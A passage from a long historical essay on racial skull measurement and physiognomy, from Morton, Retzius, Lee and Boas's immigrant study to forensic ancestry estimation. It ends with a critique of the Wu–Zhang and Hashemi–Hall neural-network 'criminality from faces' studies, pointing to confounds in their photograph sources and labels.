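Kaplan and colleagues think Gould and his critics were both wasting their time. They agree with Gould that Morton's analysis was badly flawed, but say he should have stopped there instead of producing a better-looking set of averages from the same skulls. Lewis and colleagues then defended Morton's averages.

They object first that it is unclear what Morton's averages are averages of. His "American" race could include or exclude people with one European grandparent, and a people that disease and war had nearly wiped out by 1839 could be weighted by its numbers then or by its numbers before Europeans arrived. They compare this to finding the average height of a kind of tree that has one common species and one rare one. You could average over all the trees or over the two species, and which is right depends on why you want to know. Morton's groups were not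 populations in any sense a biologist would now accept, and even if they had been, the skulls that happened to reach Philadelphia were not a fair sample of them.

They also found that the variance among individual skulls was 44 times the variance among Morton's races. Because race accounted for so little of the variation, small choices about which skulls to leave out can reorder the whole ranking. In Morton's 1849 table, for instance, the Caucasian lead over the Negro group is about seven cubic inches if the Indians and Egyptians are left out, but under two if they are included.

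Asher disagrees that the skulls are useless. Many animals tend to have larger bodies in colder places, a pattern known as Bergmann's rule, probably because large bodies hold heat better. Asher ignored race, averaged the sizes of Morton's skulls by degree of latitude, and found that in the northern hemisphere they got larger towards the pole, as did Tiedemann's. Of the 17 places in Morton's data beyond 45 degrees latitude, 14 had skulls in the larger half, compared with 36 of the 77 places nearer the equator.

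The pattern is real but rough. Unlike his northern skulls, Morton's southern skulls got smaller towards the pole, although he had very few from far south. When Asher replaced latitude with temperature, the correlation in Morton's data was no longer significant. The northern result is believable because a much larger modern collection shows the same pattern more strongly. This partly answers Kaplan and colleagues, since a haphazard collection can contain a true pattern, though a better collection was needed to show which pattern to trust.

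Morton's skull measurements do not support his racial ranking. Larger bodies have larger heads, and Morton recorded no body sizes, so he could not have known whether a difference in skull size reflected anything more than a difference in build. Asher accepts that brain volume has some correlation with intelligence test scores, but adds that heavyweight wrestlers will on average have bigger brains than mathematicians.

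### A clean bill of health for the wrong thing

Lewis and colleagues checked the accuracy of the measurements in Morton's 1849 catalogue and found that 301 of the 308 skulls were close enough. The errors were also not worse for some races than for others. Lewis and colleagues concluded that sound methods can protect results from a biased scientist, which seems right for the volumes of individual skulls.

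The method gave no such protection to how Morton used the volumes afterwards. He decided which peoples to group together and whose small skulls to leave out of the comparison, and when he couldn't calculate a nine-cubic-inch gap, he estimated one. Someone remeasuring the skulls with lead shot would have had no reason to examine these choices. They would have had to ask what the averages were for, and whether a person's abilities could be inferred from the volume of their skull.

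The psychologist J. Philippe Rushton cited Morton's 1849 figures in support of his own ranking of races by brain size, and wrote in 2003 that they had "stood the test of time". Unlike Morton, he ranked East Asians first. In *How "Caucasoids" got such big crania and why they shrank*, Lieberman (2001) connects this change with the economic success of several Asian countries, and notes that Rushton based his ranking partly on data from anthropologists who had rejected racial hierarchies. According to Kaplan and colleagues, members of the white supremacist website Stormfront welcomed the 2011 remeasurement as proof that Gould was a fraud.

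## Franz Boas, the cephalic index and the decline of racial skull measurement

While Morton measured the capacity of skulls, his Swedish contemporary Anders Retzius was more interested in their shape. In the early 1840s Retzius began dividing peoples into the long-headed (dolichocephalic) and the round-headed (brachycephalic). Anthropologists expressed head shape as the cephalic index, the head's breadth as a percentage of its length, which anyone with callipers could measure on a living person.

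The zoologist W. F. R. Weldon, for example, had a head 160 millimetres broad and 193.5 long:

160 ÷ 193.5 × 100 = 82.7

The scale that Paul Broca drew up in Paris for bare skulls classed an index of 75 or less as long-headed and one above 83.3 as round-headed, with three grades in between. Weldon's index, measured on his living head, fell just short of round-headed. Lee and Pearson (1901), who published his measurements, estimated that flesh adds about 11 millimetres to each dimension of a living head. Subtracting this lowers his index to 81.6.

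### Sorting Europe by head shape

Retzius classified Swedes as long-headed, and Finns, Lapps and Slavs as round-headed. He believed that round-headed peoples had lived in Europe first and that the Basques were a remnant of them. In 1862 Broca obtained sixty Basque skulls from a Spanish churchyard and found that most were not round. The finding badly damaged Retzius's theory, but Broca and his successors continued to measure skulls and use the index.

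Baker's *The Racist Anti-Racism of American Anthropology* describes how the American economist William Ripley used the cephalic index in 1899 to divide Europeans into three races. Ripley's Teutons were long-headed, tall and pale, his Alpines round-headed and stocky, and his Mediterraneans long-headed, short and dark. He admitted that local circumstances could alter height and colouring, and he relied on head shape because he considered it to have "immunity from all disturbance from physical environment". But his Teutons and Mediterraneans were both long-headed, so he had to distinguish them by height and colouring, which he trusted less.

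Others used the index more aggressively. The French anthropologist Georges Vacher de Lapouge treated long-headed "Aryans" as Europe's natural masters. In the 1880s he predicted that people would kill each other by the millions over a difference of one or two degrees in the index. In British India, the official Herbert Risley measured heads and noses to sort castes and tribes into racial types.

### Alice Lee's test of skull size

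Alice Lee taught at Bedford College, a women's college in London, and worked with the statistician Karl Pearson. Scientists often argued that women's smaller brains made them less able than men. Lee thought they should first find out whether brain size had anything to do with ability among men alone, or among women alone. Nobody can fill a living head with shot, so she needed a formula. She based one on skulls whose capacity other people had measured directly, and for men it came to

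C = 0.000337 (L − 11)(B − 11)(H − 11) + 406

where L, B and H are the length, breadth and height of the head in millimetres and C is the capacity in cubic centimetres. Weldon's head was 143 millimetres high, which gives him 1,616. Lee put the average error for a single skull at 3 to 4 per cent.

Lee applied her formulae to three groups. Thirty-five anatomists had agreed to be measured at a meeting in Dublin in 1898, and a journal had printed the results, nearly all with names. Pearson measured 25 members of the teaching staff at University College London. Lee and a colleague, C. D. Fawcett, measured 30 Bedford College students.

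The eighteen anatomists with the largest estimated skull capacities averaged 1,601 cubic centimetres, and the other seventeen averaged 1,468. Lee wrote that it would take a bold man to claim that the larger-headed half was cleverer. J. Kollmann, whom she considered one of the ablest anthropologists alive, had the smallest estimated capacity. Because Lee knew the students' work, she could also sort them by ability into ten clever, ten medium and ten dull. She found no correspondence between this list and one sorted by capacity. One student, at 1,647 cubic centimetres, had a larger estimated capacity than all but three of the anatomists.

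Sir William Turner of Edinburgh ranked 28th of the 35. He also examined the doctoral thesis in which Lee reported this, and he rejected its premise and attacked its quality and originality. The University of London gave her the degree in 1901, after Francis Galton stepped in to settle the dispute.

Lee's samples were small, and almost everyone in them had already passed some intellectual test, which makes a correlation hard to detect. Lee herself also noted that the anatomists and the University College staff had slightly larger heads on average than the men measured at British Association meetings. *On the Correlation of the Mental and Physical Characters in man* (Lee, Lewenz and Pearson, 1903), a later study of Cambridge graduates, gives firmer figures of 0.086 for the correlation of intelligence with head length and 0.045 for its correlation with head breadth. Squaring these correlations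 shows that each measurement accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variation in intelligence.

Lee also gave reasons to doubt the racial tables. Two careful investigators who measured the same fifty or so skulls differed by about 30 cubic centimetres on average. French skulls measured in Paris averaged 87 cubic centimetres more than French skulls measured in Germany, a bigger gap than the 73 between Bavarians and Malays in the same table. She attributed most of the French discrepancy to differences in method. But she did not reject racial ranking. According to MacTutor's *Extracts from Alice Lee's papers*, she never opposed Pearson's racial views, and in 1901 she suggested that the folds of the brain might distinguish races better than its size.

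### Boas measures New York

Franz Boas, a German Jewish immigrant who taught anthropology at Columbia University, complained in 1899 that his colleagues used the cephalic index without asking what it meant biologically. In 1908 he got a chance to test it. Congress had set up an Immigration Commission to study newcomers from southern and eastern Europe, and Boas proposed to measure 120,000 of them for $19,510. He promised that the work would "settle once for all" whether they could assimilate. Baker reports that two Cornell anthropologists liked the plan but thought this promise too enthusiastic, and that the commission gave Boas $1,000 to start.

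The study Boas carried out was smaller, but *Heredity, Environment, and Cranial Form*, by Gravlee, Bernard and Leonard, reports that he and 13 assistants still measured 17,821 people between 1908 and 1910. About 6,000 were East European Jews, whom Boas called "Hebrews". Bohemians, Sicilians and Neapolitans numbered around 3,000 each, and there were smaller groups of Poles, Scots, and Hungarians and Slovaks. Roughly 40 per cent of the people measured had been born in the United States. The team recorded height, head length and breadth, face width, and hair colour. Boas then compared children born in Europe with American-born children of the same group, sex and age.

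Jewish boys born in America had heads 2.2 millimetres longer and 1.8 millimetres narrower than those born in Europe. For a head 180 millimetres long and 151 wide, those changes would lower the cephalic index from 83.9 to 81.9. Among Sicilians, the index rose by 1.3 points in boys and 1.8 in girls. In Boas's round figures, the Jewish average fell from 83 to 81 and the Sicilian average rose from 78 to over 80, nearly closing a gap of five points.

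He expected people to attack this and ran three more comparisons:

- Children born more than ten years after their mother's arrival had changed more than those born sooner.
- Children born in America differed more from their own parents than children born in Europe did. This helped to rule out the possibility that earlier immigrants had simply been a different sort of people.
- The difference remained when he matched children born in Europe in a given year with American-born children whose mothers had left Europe that same year, so a change in Europe could not easily explain it.

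A two-point change in the index amounts to only a few millimetres of head length or width, too little to notice in everyday life. But Ripley and others had chosen the index because they believed that surroundings could not affect it. If it can shift by two points in a generation, an anthropologist who finds an average of 81 in one graveyard and 83 in another can't tell whether the graveyards hold two races or one people who had lived under different conditions.

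Boas told the commission that if heads changed, "the whole bodily and mental make-up of the immigrants may change". This went further than his measurements allowed, since he had not tested anybody's mind. Newspapers went further still, with headlines such as "America Changes Immigrant's Form". The commission dismissed his conclusions. Other critics attributed his results to bad measuring or a high rate of illegitimacy among immigrants, and in 1928 Boas answered them by publishing 504 pages of handwritten raw data.

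Baker makes a different objection to Boas, whose position he calls racist anti-racism. Boas thought the differences among Europeans were too small to be called racial, but he still used the word "race" for the largest divisions of mankind. In 1910 he told the conference that founded the NAACP, the American civil rights organisation, that an "influx of white blood" would help to solve the race problem. His immigrant study helped Jews and Italians to be counted as white, but it contained nothing about Black Americans.

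### Two reanalyses and one set of numbers

Almost nobody used Boas's 504 pages of data until two teams entered them into computers at about the same time. Corey Sparks and Richard Jantz concluded in *A Reassessment of Human Cranial Plasticity* (2002) that Boas had been wrong, but Gravlee and colleagues concluded the next year that he had been mostly right.

The published data cover 13,836 people, about 4,000 fewer than Boas said he had measured, and nobody has explained the shortfall. From them, Gravlee and colleagues calculated the average index of immigrants' children aged 25 and under, adjusted for age and sex:

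| Group | Born in Europe | Born in the United States | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| East European Jewish | 84.6 | 82.9 | −1.7 |
| Bohemian | 85.9 | 85.0 | −0.9 |
| Neapolitan ("Central Italian") | 82.1 | 83.0 | +0.9 |
| Sicilian | 79.0 | 80.3 | +1.4 |
| Scottish | 79.5 | 78.4 | −1.1 |
| Hungarian and Slovak | 85.4 | 84.8 | −0.6 |
| Polish | 84.4 | 84.3 | −0.1 |

The changes in the four largest groups are very unlikely to be due to chance. The other three samples were too small to be conclusive. The gap between Jews and Sicilians shrank from 5.7 points to 2.6, so about half of it remained, much more than Boas's round figures suggest.

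Boas's claim about the time between a mother's arrival and her child's birth was poorly supported, as that interval explained less than 2 per cent of the variation in any group. The comparison of children with their parents gave stronger support. The correlation between a child's index and the average of both parents' was 0.64 for children born in Europe and 0.43 for those born in America. The correlation with mothers fell as much as the correlation with fathers, which rules out illegitimacy as the explanation. But Gravlee and colleagues pooled all the groups for this calculation, and differences in the mix of groups between the European-born and the American-born may account for part of the drop.

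Sparks and Jantz relied mainly on heritability, the share of variation within a population that is associated with genetic differences. They estimated it at 0.55 for head length and 0.61 for head breadth. They also found that ethnic group accounted for far more of the variation than birthplace. In their reply, *Boas's Changes in Bodily Form*, Gravlee, Bernard and Leonard accepted that genes matter a great deal to head shape but denied that this counted against Boas. Suppose every child in a village eats the same poor diet. Differences in height will then be mostly genetic, so heritability will be high, yet all the children may grow taller if the food improves. Gravlee and colleagues also quoted Boas's 1912 view that the evidence favoured "a strictly limited plasticity".

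The two teams largely agree about the numbers but disagree about what Boas claimed. Sparks and Jantz were arguing against the belief that the environment can give a head almost any shape. Some later anthropologists credited Boas with showing this, encouraged by his phrase "far-reaching changes". According to a modern genetics paper, *Mapping genetic variants for cranial vault shape in humans*, he probably underestimated the influence of genes. But Ripley's racial classification depended on a stable cephalic index, and both reanalyses support Boas's finding that the index can change.

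They leave open what caused the change. Jantz (2004), in *The Meaning and Consequences of Morphological Variation*, suggested that the way East European Jewish families swaddled and bedded their babies could have affected skull shape. The families gave up these practices in America. Boas had considered this explanation and rejected it because Sicilians' heads changed too, without any such change in child care. Jantz thought poor growth might explain the Sicilian change separately. In 1909 southern Italians earned $9.61 a week, against $13.15 for Jewish immigrants, and worse-fed children tend to have shorter heads as well as shorter bodies. Jantz and Logan (2010), in *Why does head form change in children of immigrants?*, tested both ideas on Boas's data and found support for each.

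If they are right, Boas was wrong to suppose that a general American environment was drawing heads towards a common type. Their explanation still counts against racial classification by head shape, because the measurements would have partly reflected how people put their babies to bed.

### Racial examinations under the Nazis

Boas had published his results more than twenty years before Germany passed the Nuremberg racial laws in 1935. The regime held that Jews were a biological race, but it had no bodily measurement that could identify them. Officials mostly used documents to apply the laws. A decree that November counted people as Jewish if three or more of their grandparents had belonged to the Jewish religious community, so the usual evidence was a parish or synagogue register.

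When a person's papers were missing or disputed, the Reich Kinship Office could order a report from an anthropological institute. For example, a man whose birth certificate named a Jewish father might claim that his real father was a non-Jewish neighbour. Examiners compared his ears, nose, eye colour, fingerprints and head measurements with those of his supposed relatives, and gave an opinion on whether he looked Jewish. Eugen Fischer's institute in Berlin produced such reports, as did Otmar von Verschuer's in Frankfurt, where Josef Mengele was an assistant. Later, the result could determine whether a person was deported.

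The SS used cruder inspections on a far larger scale. Its race office first vetted men who wanted to join the SS or to marry. In occupied Poland, its examiners filled in cards listing some twenty bodily features, including head shape, and graded people by their supposed racial value. The grade could decide whether a family got German papers or lost its farm, and whether officials took a child away to be raised as German.

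People also used measurement to try to prevent deportations. In the occupied Netherlands, the anthropologist Arie de Froe measured Jews of Portuguese descent and wrote a report arguing that they were not racially Jewish. The report delayed their deportation. In February 1944, SS men inspected those still held at the Westerbork camp, decided that they were racially inferior anyway, and deported them.

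Better evidence about the cephalic index could hardly have stopped the paternity reports or the SS grading. Examiners in paternity cases were asked a question that had a right answer, though they had no reliable way of finding it. The SS examiners applied a ranking that their own office had made up, so there was no correct grade to find.

### The statements of 1950, 1951 and 2019

After the Second World War UNESCO, the United Nations body for education and science, tried to get scientists to jointly reject racial doctrine. A panel met in Paris in December 1949, and UNESCO published the panel's statement in July 1950. The panel called race less a biological fact than a social myth and wanted people to say "ethnic groups" instead of "race". It also claimed that humans have an inborn drive towards cooperation, and that biology therefore supported universal brotherhood.

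Many geneticists and physical anthropologists objected. The encyclopedia entry *UNESCO Statements on Race* notes that most of the panel were social scientists, though the subject was largely biological. Duedahl, in *From Racial Strangers to Ethnic Minorities*, sees the quarrel as being about whether natural or social scientists had the authority to define race. UNESCO convened a second panel, of biologists and anthropologists, which produced a more cautious text in June 1951, *Statement on the nature of race and race differences* (Bergman, Dahlberg and colleagues, 1951). It kept race as a way of classifying people by physical traits, dropped the claim about brotherhood, and said that scientists had found no proof of inborn differences in intelligence between groups.

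Scientists did not agree on the new statement either. In UNESCO's *The Race Concept* (1952), the statement takes up about six pages, and the comments, criticisms and rival drafts take up about seventy-five. UNESCO invited Fischer, among other scientists, to comment. The geneticist and statistician Ronald Fisher objected that human groups differ in inborn intellectual and emotional capacity. *Antirracismo e os usos da ciência no pós-2a. Guerra Mundial*, a history of the two statements, argues that UNESCO had expected the Nazi genocide to unite scientists against the concept of race, but that the genocide had not done so.

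The American Association of Physical Anthropologists was much blunter in 2019. It stated that race had never been an accurate description of human biological variation, and that people do not fall into distinct continental types. It traced racial classification to European colonialism and admitted that the profession had helped give it authority. By then, few members would still have defended Ripley's three races.

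### Did better science end it?

Research arguably contributed to the decline of racial skull measurement. Lee showed that skull size was a poor guide to ability, Boas's study of immigrants showed that the cephalic index could change, and geneticists later found other ways to study descent. Jantz, who is critical of the legend around Boas, agrees that the immigrant study began the decline of skull measurement in racial typology.

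The dates don't fit this account well, though. Congress had Boas's report by the end of 1909, yet in 1924 it passed an immigration law that drastically cut arrivals from southern and eastern Europe. Carleton Coon, an American anthropologist, still classified Europeans partly by cephalic index in a 1939 book. The holdouts also included a skilled statistician, Fisher, who objected to the UNESCO statement. He had invented the analysis of variance, the method both modern teams used on Boas's data, and in 1937 he and a colleague published what Gravlee and colleagues regard as the most serious criticism of the reliability of Boas's measurements.

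In *The Retreat of Scientific Racism* (1992), the historian Elazar Barkan attributes the change in Britain and the United States largely to politics and to who had entered the profession. Boas and many of his students were Jews, several of his best-known students were women, and leading British critics of racial science such as J. B. S. Haldane and Lancelot Hogben were on the left. They had reasons to doubt a ranking that their established colleagues took for granted. Those colleagues were slow to speak out even against the Nazis. By Barkan's account, the Harvard anthropologist Earnest Hooton drafted a statement on race in the mid-1930s and sent it to seven leading physical anthropologists, and only one would endorse it. By the end of 1938, Boas and his allies had collected more than 1,200 scientists' signatures on a manifesto. Germany's conduct had become much harder to ignore in those years,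 while the biology had changed little.

Lee was an outsider with an obvious interest in refuting claims about women's brains. She refuted them well but did not challenge her mentor's racial views, so being an outsider does not fully explain which beliefs she questioned. Newcomers were more likely to test the beliefs that hurt them, but they also needed results that a hostile examiner could not dismiss, which Lee and Boas produced.

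Most plausibly, the evidence made racial craniometry vulnerable, but politics and recruitment determined when most scientists gave it up, decades after the evidence was published. The delay is a reason to doubt that published criticism can stop a practice by itself.

### What forensic anthropologists still infer from skulls

A form of skull measurement is still used in police work. When someone finds a skeleton in the United States, a forensic anthropologist usually estimates its sex, age, height and ancestry so that investigators can search the lists of missing people. Many use FORDISC, a program Jantz developed with Stephen Ousley. The user enters skull measurements, and the program calculates which of its reference groups they most resemble. In 2002, Jantz and Sparks complained that critics were using Boas's immigrant study to discredit skull measurement in forensic work.

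He has a reasonable case that skulls carry information about descent. In 2004 he cited studies in which skull variation between populations broadly matched variation in genetic markers that natural selection does not affect. He also showed that American skulls have changed shape since the nineteenth century. Among white Americans born between 1850 and 1970, the height of the braincase rose from 88 to 92 per cent of a standard measure of its size, while the breadth of its base fell from 85 to 82 per cent. Black Americans' skulls changed in much the same way, and according to Sparks and Jantz the two groups have not converged. Skulls therefore still reflect descent after the environment changes, but a program that compared a modern skull only with nineteenth-century ones could easily get its ancestry wrong.

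Thomas, Parks and Richard (2017) checked 99 solved American cases and found that anthropologists had estimated ancestry correctly in about nine out of ten. The true accuracy may be lower, because a wrong estimate can keep a case from being solved, and the study included only solved cases.

Norman Sauer, a forensic anthropologist, asked in 1992 why his colleagues were so good at identifying races if races don't exist. He answered that they were predicting a social label. Americans' ancestors came disproportionately from a few widely separated parts of the world, and Americans sort one another roughly by those origins, so a skull is a fair guide to the race listed on a missing-person report. A program's success at predicting that label doesn't show that humanity divides into those groups, and the program does worse when it has no suitable group to choose from. When Frank Williams and colleagues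 ran ancient Nubian skulls through an earlier version of FORDISC in 2005, it classified them into populations from several parts of the world.

In 2020, Jonathan Bethard and Elizabeth DiGangi called for forensic anthropologists to stop estimating ancestry. They argued that whenever anthropologists report ancestry, they tell the police that race can be read from bone, and that a label such as "Black" may lead biased investigators to put less effort into a case. Kyra Stull and colleagues replied in 2021 that giving up the estimates would make identification harder, and that anthropologists should improve the methods instead. Also in 2021, Ann Ross and Marin Pilloud proposed that anthropologists stop using three or four continental groups and instead estimate "population affinity", meaning a skull's similarity to particular populations with known histories.

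This would address part of Bethard and DiGangi's complaint, since "similar to modern Guatemalans", for example, is more useful than "Mongoloid" and less like Ripley's categories. It wouldn't address the charge that ancestry estimates lead detectives to neglect cases. Accuracy rates can't settle that either, because even a correct estimate might have this effect. Someone would have to compare how quickly investigators identify the dead with and without an ancestry estimate.

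## Criminality inferred from faces, from Lombroso to neural networks

The Italian physician Cesare Lombroso studied the heads and faces of prisoners to find out why they had become criminals. He recalled that he began by measuring the skulls of mental patients, and then looked for physical differences between criminals and the insane. His central idea came from the skull of Giuseppe Villella, a southern Italian with a reputation as a thief. Lombroso found a small hollow at the back of the skull that reminded him of the skulls of apes, rodents and "inferior races". He decided that Villella was a throwback to an earlier stage of evolution, a condition he called atavism.

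In *L'uomo delinquente* (1876), Lombroso argued that many offenders were born criminals and that a trained observer could recognise them. He looked for a sloping forehead, a lopsided face, and unusual jaws, eyes and ears. He counted any marked departure from the average as an anomaly, and considered a man with several anomalies morally defective. But nearly everybody departs from the average in some feature, so counting anomalies in criminals can't show a link to crime without the same count for non-criminals.

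Lombroso's daughter, Lombroso-Ferrero (1914), writes in *Charles Goring's the English Convict a Symposium* that he proposed a test of his theories at a stormy congress in Paris in 1889. A committee of supporters and opponents would examine 100 born criminals, 100 people with criminal tendencies and 100 normal people, and he promised to retract his theories if the groups turned out to be identical. The committee never carried out the plan, saying that nobody could sort people into the three groups accurately. Lombroso-Ferrero calls this a pretext, but the objection was fair, because the committee would have needed to know how to recognise a born criminal before it could choose 100 of them.

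### Galton's composite photographs

In the late 1870s, Francis Galton used photography to look for a typical criminal face. He obtained prison photographs of convicts, grouped by offence. He aligned the eyes of several men and exposed each portrait briefly onto the same photographic plate. Features the men shared would appear clearly, while anything peculiar to one man would leave only a faint trace. If violent robbers had a typical face, the combined image should have shown it.

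Galton's composite portraits of convicts showed ordinary men who were better looking than most of the convicts in them. Galton admitted that the composites did not look like criminals and that the villainous irregularities of the separate faces had disappeared, as one would expect if the convicts' odd features had nothing in common. Da Hora sees the composites as forerunners of modern face recognition.

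### Goring measures English convicts

Doctors sympathetic to Lombroso began a much larger test at Parkhurst prison. Charles Goring, a prison medical officer who thought Lombroso's criminology was a superstition, took it over. According to *Pioneers in Criminology XIV* (Driver, 1957), Goring and his colleagues collected data on 96 traits of more than 3,000 convicts, with help from Karl Pearson's laboratory, and Goring published the results as *The English Convict* in 1913.

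Goring had little data on law-abiding men, so he mostly compared convicts with one another. He reasoned that if a criminal tendency left marks on the body, burglars should look different from forgers, and men with many convictions should have stronger marks than men with one. Only six of the 37 physical traits had a correlation above 0.15 with type of crime. The average correlation was 0.107, and chance alone would have produced about 0.075. The number of a man's convictions and the time he had spent in prison were unrelated to his height, weight, head circumference, cephalic index or the distance between his eyes.

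Goring also compared convicts on some traits with other groups, including Oxford and Cambridge students, London professors, German army recruits, asylum patients and the Royal Engineers. After he allowed for age, height and intelligence, the only significant difference was that convicts had slightly smaller heads than the Engineers. A newspaper reported this in 1913 under the headline "Head of the Convict", with the subheading "Crime not revealed in faces".

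Goring found that convicts, apart from those guilty of fraud, were shorter and lighter than other men of the same social class. Thieves and burglars, about 90 per cent of the total, were slightly built, while violent offenders were strong. He thought a weak man had less chance of escaping the police, so the difference in build could partly reflect who got caught. He also thought that convicts' sons, who often became convicts too, inherited their fathers' small stature.

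Goring believed that everyone had some degree of inborn criminal tendency, and did not think that crime came from poverty or bad schooling. He reported a correlation of 0.66 between criminality and low intelligence. Lombroso-Ferrero was delighted, and wrote that he had become "more Lombrosian than Lombroso". She was right that Goring considered crime partly constitutional, but the findings that pleased her concerned build, intelligence and family history, and none of them would help an observer to identify a criminal from his face.

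### Wu and Zhang's 1,856 photographs

In November 2016 the engineers Xiaolin Wu, of McMaster University in Canada, and Xi Zhang, of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, posted a paper online claiming that software could distinguish criminals from other men by their faces. Their *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions* (2016) contains both the paper and a reply to its critics. Wu told Scientific American, in *How a Machine Learns Prejudice*, that he had set out to prove physiognomy wrong and that the results surprised him.

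Wu and Zhang used identity photographs of Chinese men aged 18 to 55, with no facial hair or scars. They labelled 730 of the men as criminals. Police had published 330 of those photographs to find wanted suspects, and a city police department supplied the other 400 in confidence. Wu and Zhang described this group as 235 violent and 536 non-violent offenders, which adds up to 771 rather than 730. They gathered the 1,126 photographs of non-criminals from the web. The non-criminals ranged from waiters and taxi drivers to professors, and about half had university degrees.

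Wu and Zhang cropped each photograph to the face and upper neck, shrank it to 80 by 80 pixels, converted it to grey and evened out the brightness. They trained four kinds of model. The best was a convolutional neural network, which scans an image in small patches. They trained it on nine-tenths of the photographs, tested it on the remaining tenth, and repeated this until they had tested every photograph. The network labelled 89.5 per cent of them correctly, with an AUC of 0.954. A program that labelled every man a non-criminal would have been right 61 per cent of the time.

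They also looked for features that differed between the two groups and found three. On scales from 0 to 1, the curvature of the upper lip averaged 0.58 for criminals and 0.49 for the others. The angle between lines from the tip of the nose to the corners of the mouth averaged 0.30 and 0.39, and the distance between the inner corners of the eyes averaged 0.39 and 0.41.

Wu and Zhang averaged the faces, as Galton had, and thought the average criminal face looked almost the same as the average non-criminal one. They concluded that non-criminals resemble one another more than criminals do, which they called a law of "normality". Lombroso had also thought of criminals as men who departed from the norm.

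### What the model may have learned

The biologist Carl Bergstrom and the information scientist Jevin West, both at the University of Washington, gave a simpler explanation in Calling Bullshit's *Criminal machine learning*. Organisations and individuals choose photographs for websites to make a good impression, which is not how photographs of wanted suspects are chosen. Smiling spreads the corners of the mouth and straightens the upper lip, which would account for two of the three features. Bergstrom and West saw faint smiles on the three sample non-criminals that Wu and Zhang had published and frowns on the three criminals. They saw the same contrast in the average faces that Wu and Zhang could barely tell apart.

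Smiling doesn't explain the difference in the distance between the eyes, but this was the smallest of the three differences, and Goring had found no relation between that distance and how often a man had offended.

Other critics noticed that some of the men in the sample photographs wore white collars and others did not. Wu and Zhang answered that they had cropped out the clothing before training, so the collars were not in the images the model used. But the collars suggested a difference in social class, which Wu and Zhang admitted they had not been able to control for. They guessed that the model would have done worse if they had controlled for it.

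Wu and Zhang responded to the objection about smiling by saying that they had controlled for obvious expressions but not faint ones. Their Chinese students and colleagues saw no smiles on the composite faces of non-criminals, only a more relaxed look. Wu and Zhang thereby conceded most of the objection, because a relaxed expression, like a smile, is not a permanent part of someone's face.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a scientist at Google, told Scientific American that Wu and Zhang had described their model as free of human judgement even though they relied on human courts to label people as criminals. Bergstrom and West cited evidence that juries are more likely to convict unattractive defendants. If Chinese judges have a similar bias, the model could have learned which faces lead to a conviction. Wu and Zhang accepted that treating convictions as the truth was "a serious oversight".

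They defended their result with two checks. In the first, they assigned the labels at random and retrained the models, whose accuracy fell to 48 per cent. This showed that the models had not simply memorised the photographs. But shuffling the labels also breaks the link between the label and the source of the photograph, so the check can't distinguish a model that detects criminals from one that detects photographs taken from company websites.

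In the second check they added visible noise to the photographs to mask any traces of particular cameras. The neural network's accuracy fell from 89.5 to 76.9 per cent. They emphasised how much accuracy remained, but the drop suggests that fine detail had helped the model, and it could still have detected smiles through the noise.

They also said they only wanted to see whether a machine could learn the first impressions that people form of strangers. That would have been a reasonable project, but it would have required training the model on people's impressions, and they had trained it on police records.

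### A mugshot detector

In 2020 the American researchers Hashemi and Hall reported 97 per cent accuracy in a similar study, *Criminal tendency detection from facial images and the gender bias effect*, published in the *Journal of Big Data*. They wrote that Lombroso's research had "triggered" their own. They used 5,000 mugshots from a US government collection as their criminals and 5,000 faces from five research collections as their non-criminals.

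*The "Criminality from Face" Illusion* (Bowyer, King and colleagues, 2020) listed differences between the two sets that had nothing to do with crime. The mugshots were all printed photographs digitised with one model of Kodak camera, while the other pictures were taken of live people with various cameras. The two sets also started out in different file formats, and the mugshots were originally grey, whereas Hashemi and Hall converted the other pictures from colour. According to figures that Bowyer and colleagues quote, women made up 4 per cent of the criminal set and 25 per cent of the other. Hashemi and Hall had mentioned the different sources, but thought they might have helped the model only slightly.

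Mugshots are also a poor label for criminality. American police take them at arrest, before any trial, and Rosa Parks and Martin Luther King both had them.

Bowyer and colleagues then showed how easily a model could get such a result. They took 1,721 mugshots from the same government collection and 1,721 pictures from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard research collection. A simple model trained only on the directions of edges in each image told the two sets apart with 95.9 per cent accuracy. When they ran this "criminality" model on 689 faces from a third collection, in which they expected almost nobody to have a conviction, it classified 63 per cent as criminal. Neither Wu and Zhang nor Hashemi and Hall had reported a test of this kind.

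Differences between sources of photographs can also mislead people. Researchers at Cornell University reported that volunteers could sometimes distinguish criminals from non-criminals in photographs, but the criminals' pictures were mugshots and the others showed students on campus. In a later Cornell study that took all its photographs from one source, volunteers did only slightly better than chance.

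### Why conviction is not in the face

Bowyer and colleagues go further and argue that no general criminality classifier can succeed, however carefully its developer collects the photographs. Suppose the developer has five pictures of one man, taken before he ever thought of committing a crime, after he decided to commit one, after he committed it, while he was in prison, and after his release. The developer must decide which of them to label "criminal".

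A developer who labels the man "criminal" in some or all of the five pictures must assume something that nobody has good grounds to believe. Labelling all five assumes that he was born a criminal and that it shows in his face. Starting with the second picture assumes that forming a plan changes the face, starting with the third assumes that committing the crime does, and starting with the fourth assumes that being convicted does. In the last case, the developer must also decide whether release changes the face back.

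Another difficulty is that the same conduct can make someone a criminal in one place or year and not in another, although their face is the same. Someone who uses cannabis in the United States may be breaking federal law while obeying state law. American states made marital rape a crime at different times between the mid-1970s and the mid-1990s.

This is a convincing argument against treating criminality as a bodily property, but it doesn't show that faces and convictions are uncorrelated. Courts convict far more men than women, and more young people than old, so a model that recognised only sex and age could predict convictions better than chance in a group of mixed sex and age. Such a model would give two men of the same age the same score, whatever either had done. Bowyer and colleagues call all attempts "doomed", but the word fits the search for a criminal face better than the search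 for any correlation.

Bowyer and colleagues suggest fairer tests for researchers who still want to look for signs of criminality in faces. A researcher could photograph identical twins of whom only one has a criminal record, or crop two similar-looking people from one group photograph. These designs would remove many of the confounds, although conviction would still be an imperfect label for crime. Bowyer and colleagues would also have someone else hold the test pictures and limit the number of attempts, because researchers could otherwise find a false pattern by adjusting the model until it did well on those pictures.

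### What 90 per cent accuracy would mean in a crowd

Suppose that all these objections failed and that a model really could recognise offenders. Let it have 90 per cent sensitivity, meaning that it flags 90 per cent of offenders, and 90 per cent specificity, meaning that it clears 90 per cent of everyone else. In a city of 100,000 people, 1 per cent of whom are offenders, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
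|---|---|---|---|
| Offenders | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Everyone else | 9,900 | 89,100 | 99,000 |
| Total | 10,800 | 89,200 | 100,000 |

The chance that a flagged person is an offender is

900 ÷ 10,800 = 8.3 per cent

and 11 innocent people come under suspicion for every offender. For even half the flags to be right, the model would have to clear about 99.1 per cent of innocent people instead of 90.

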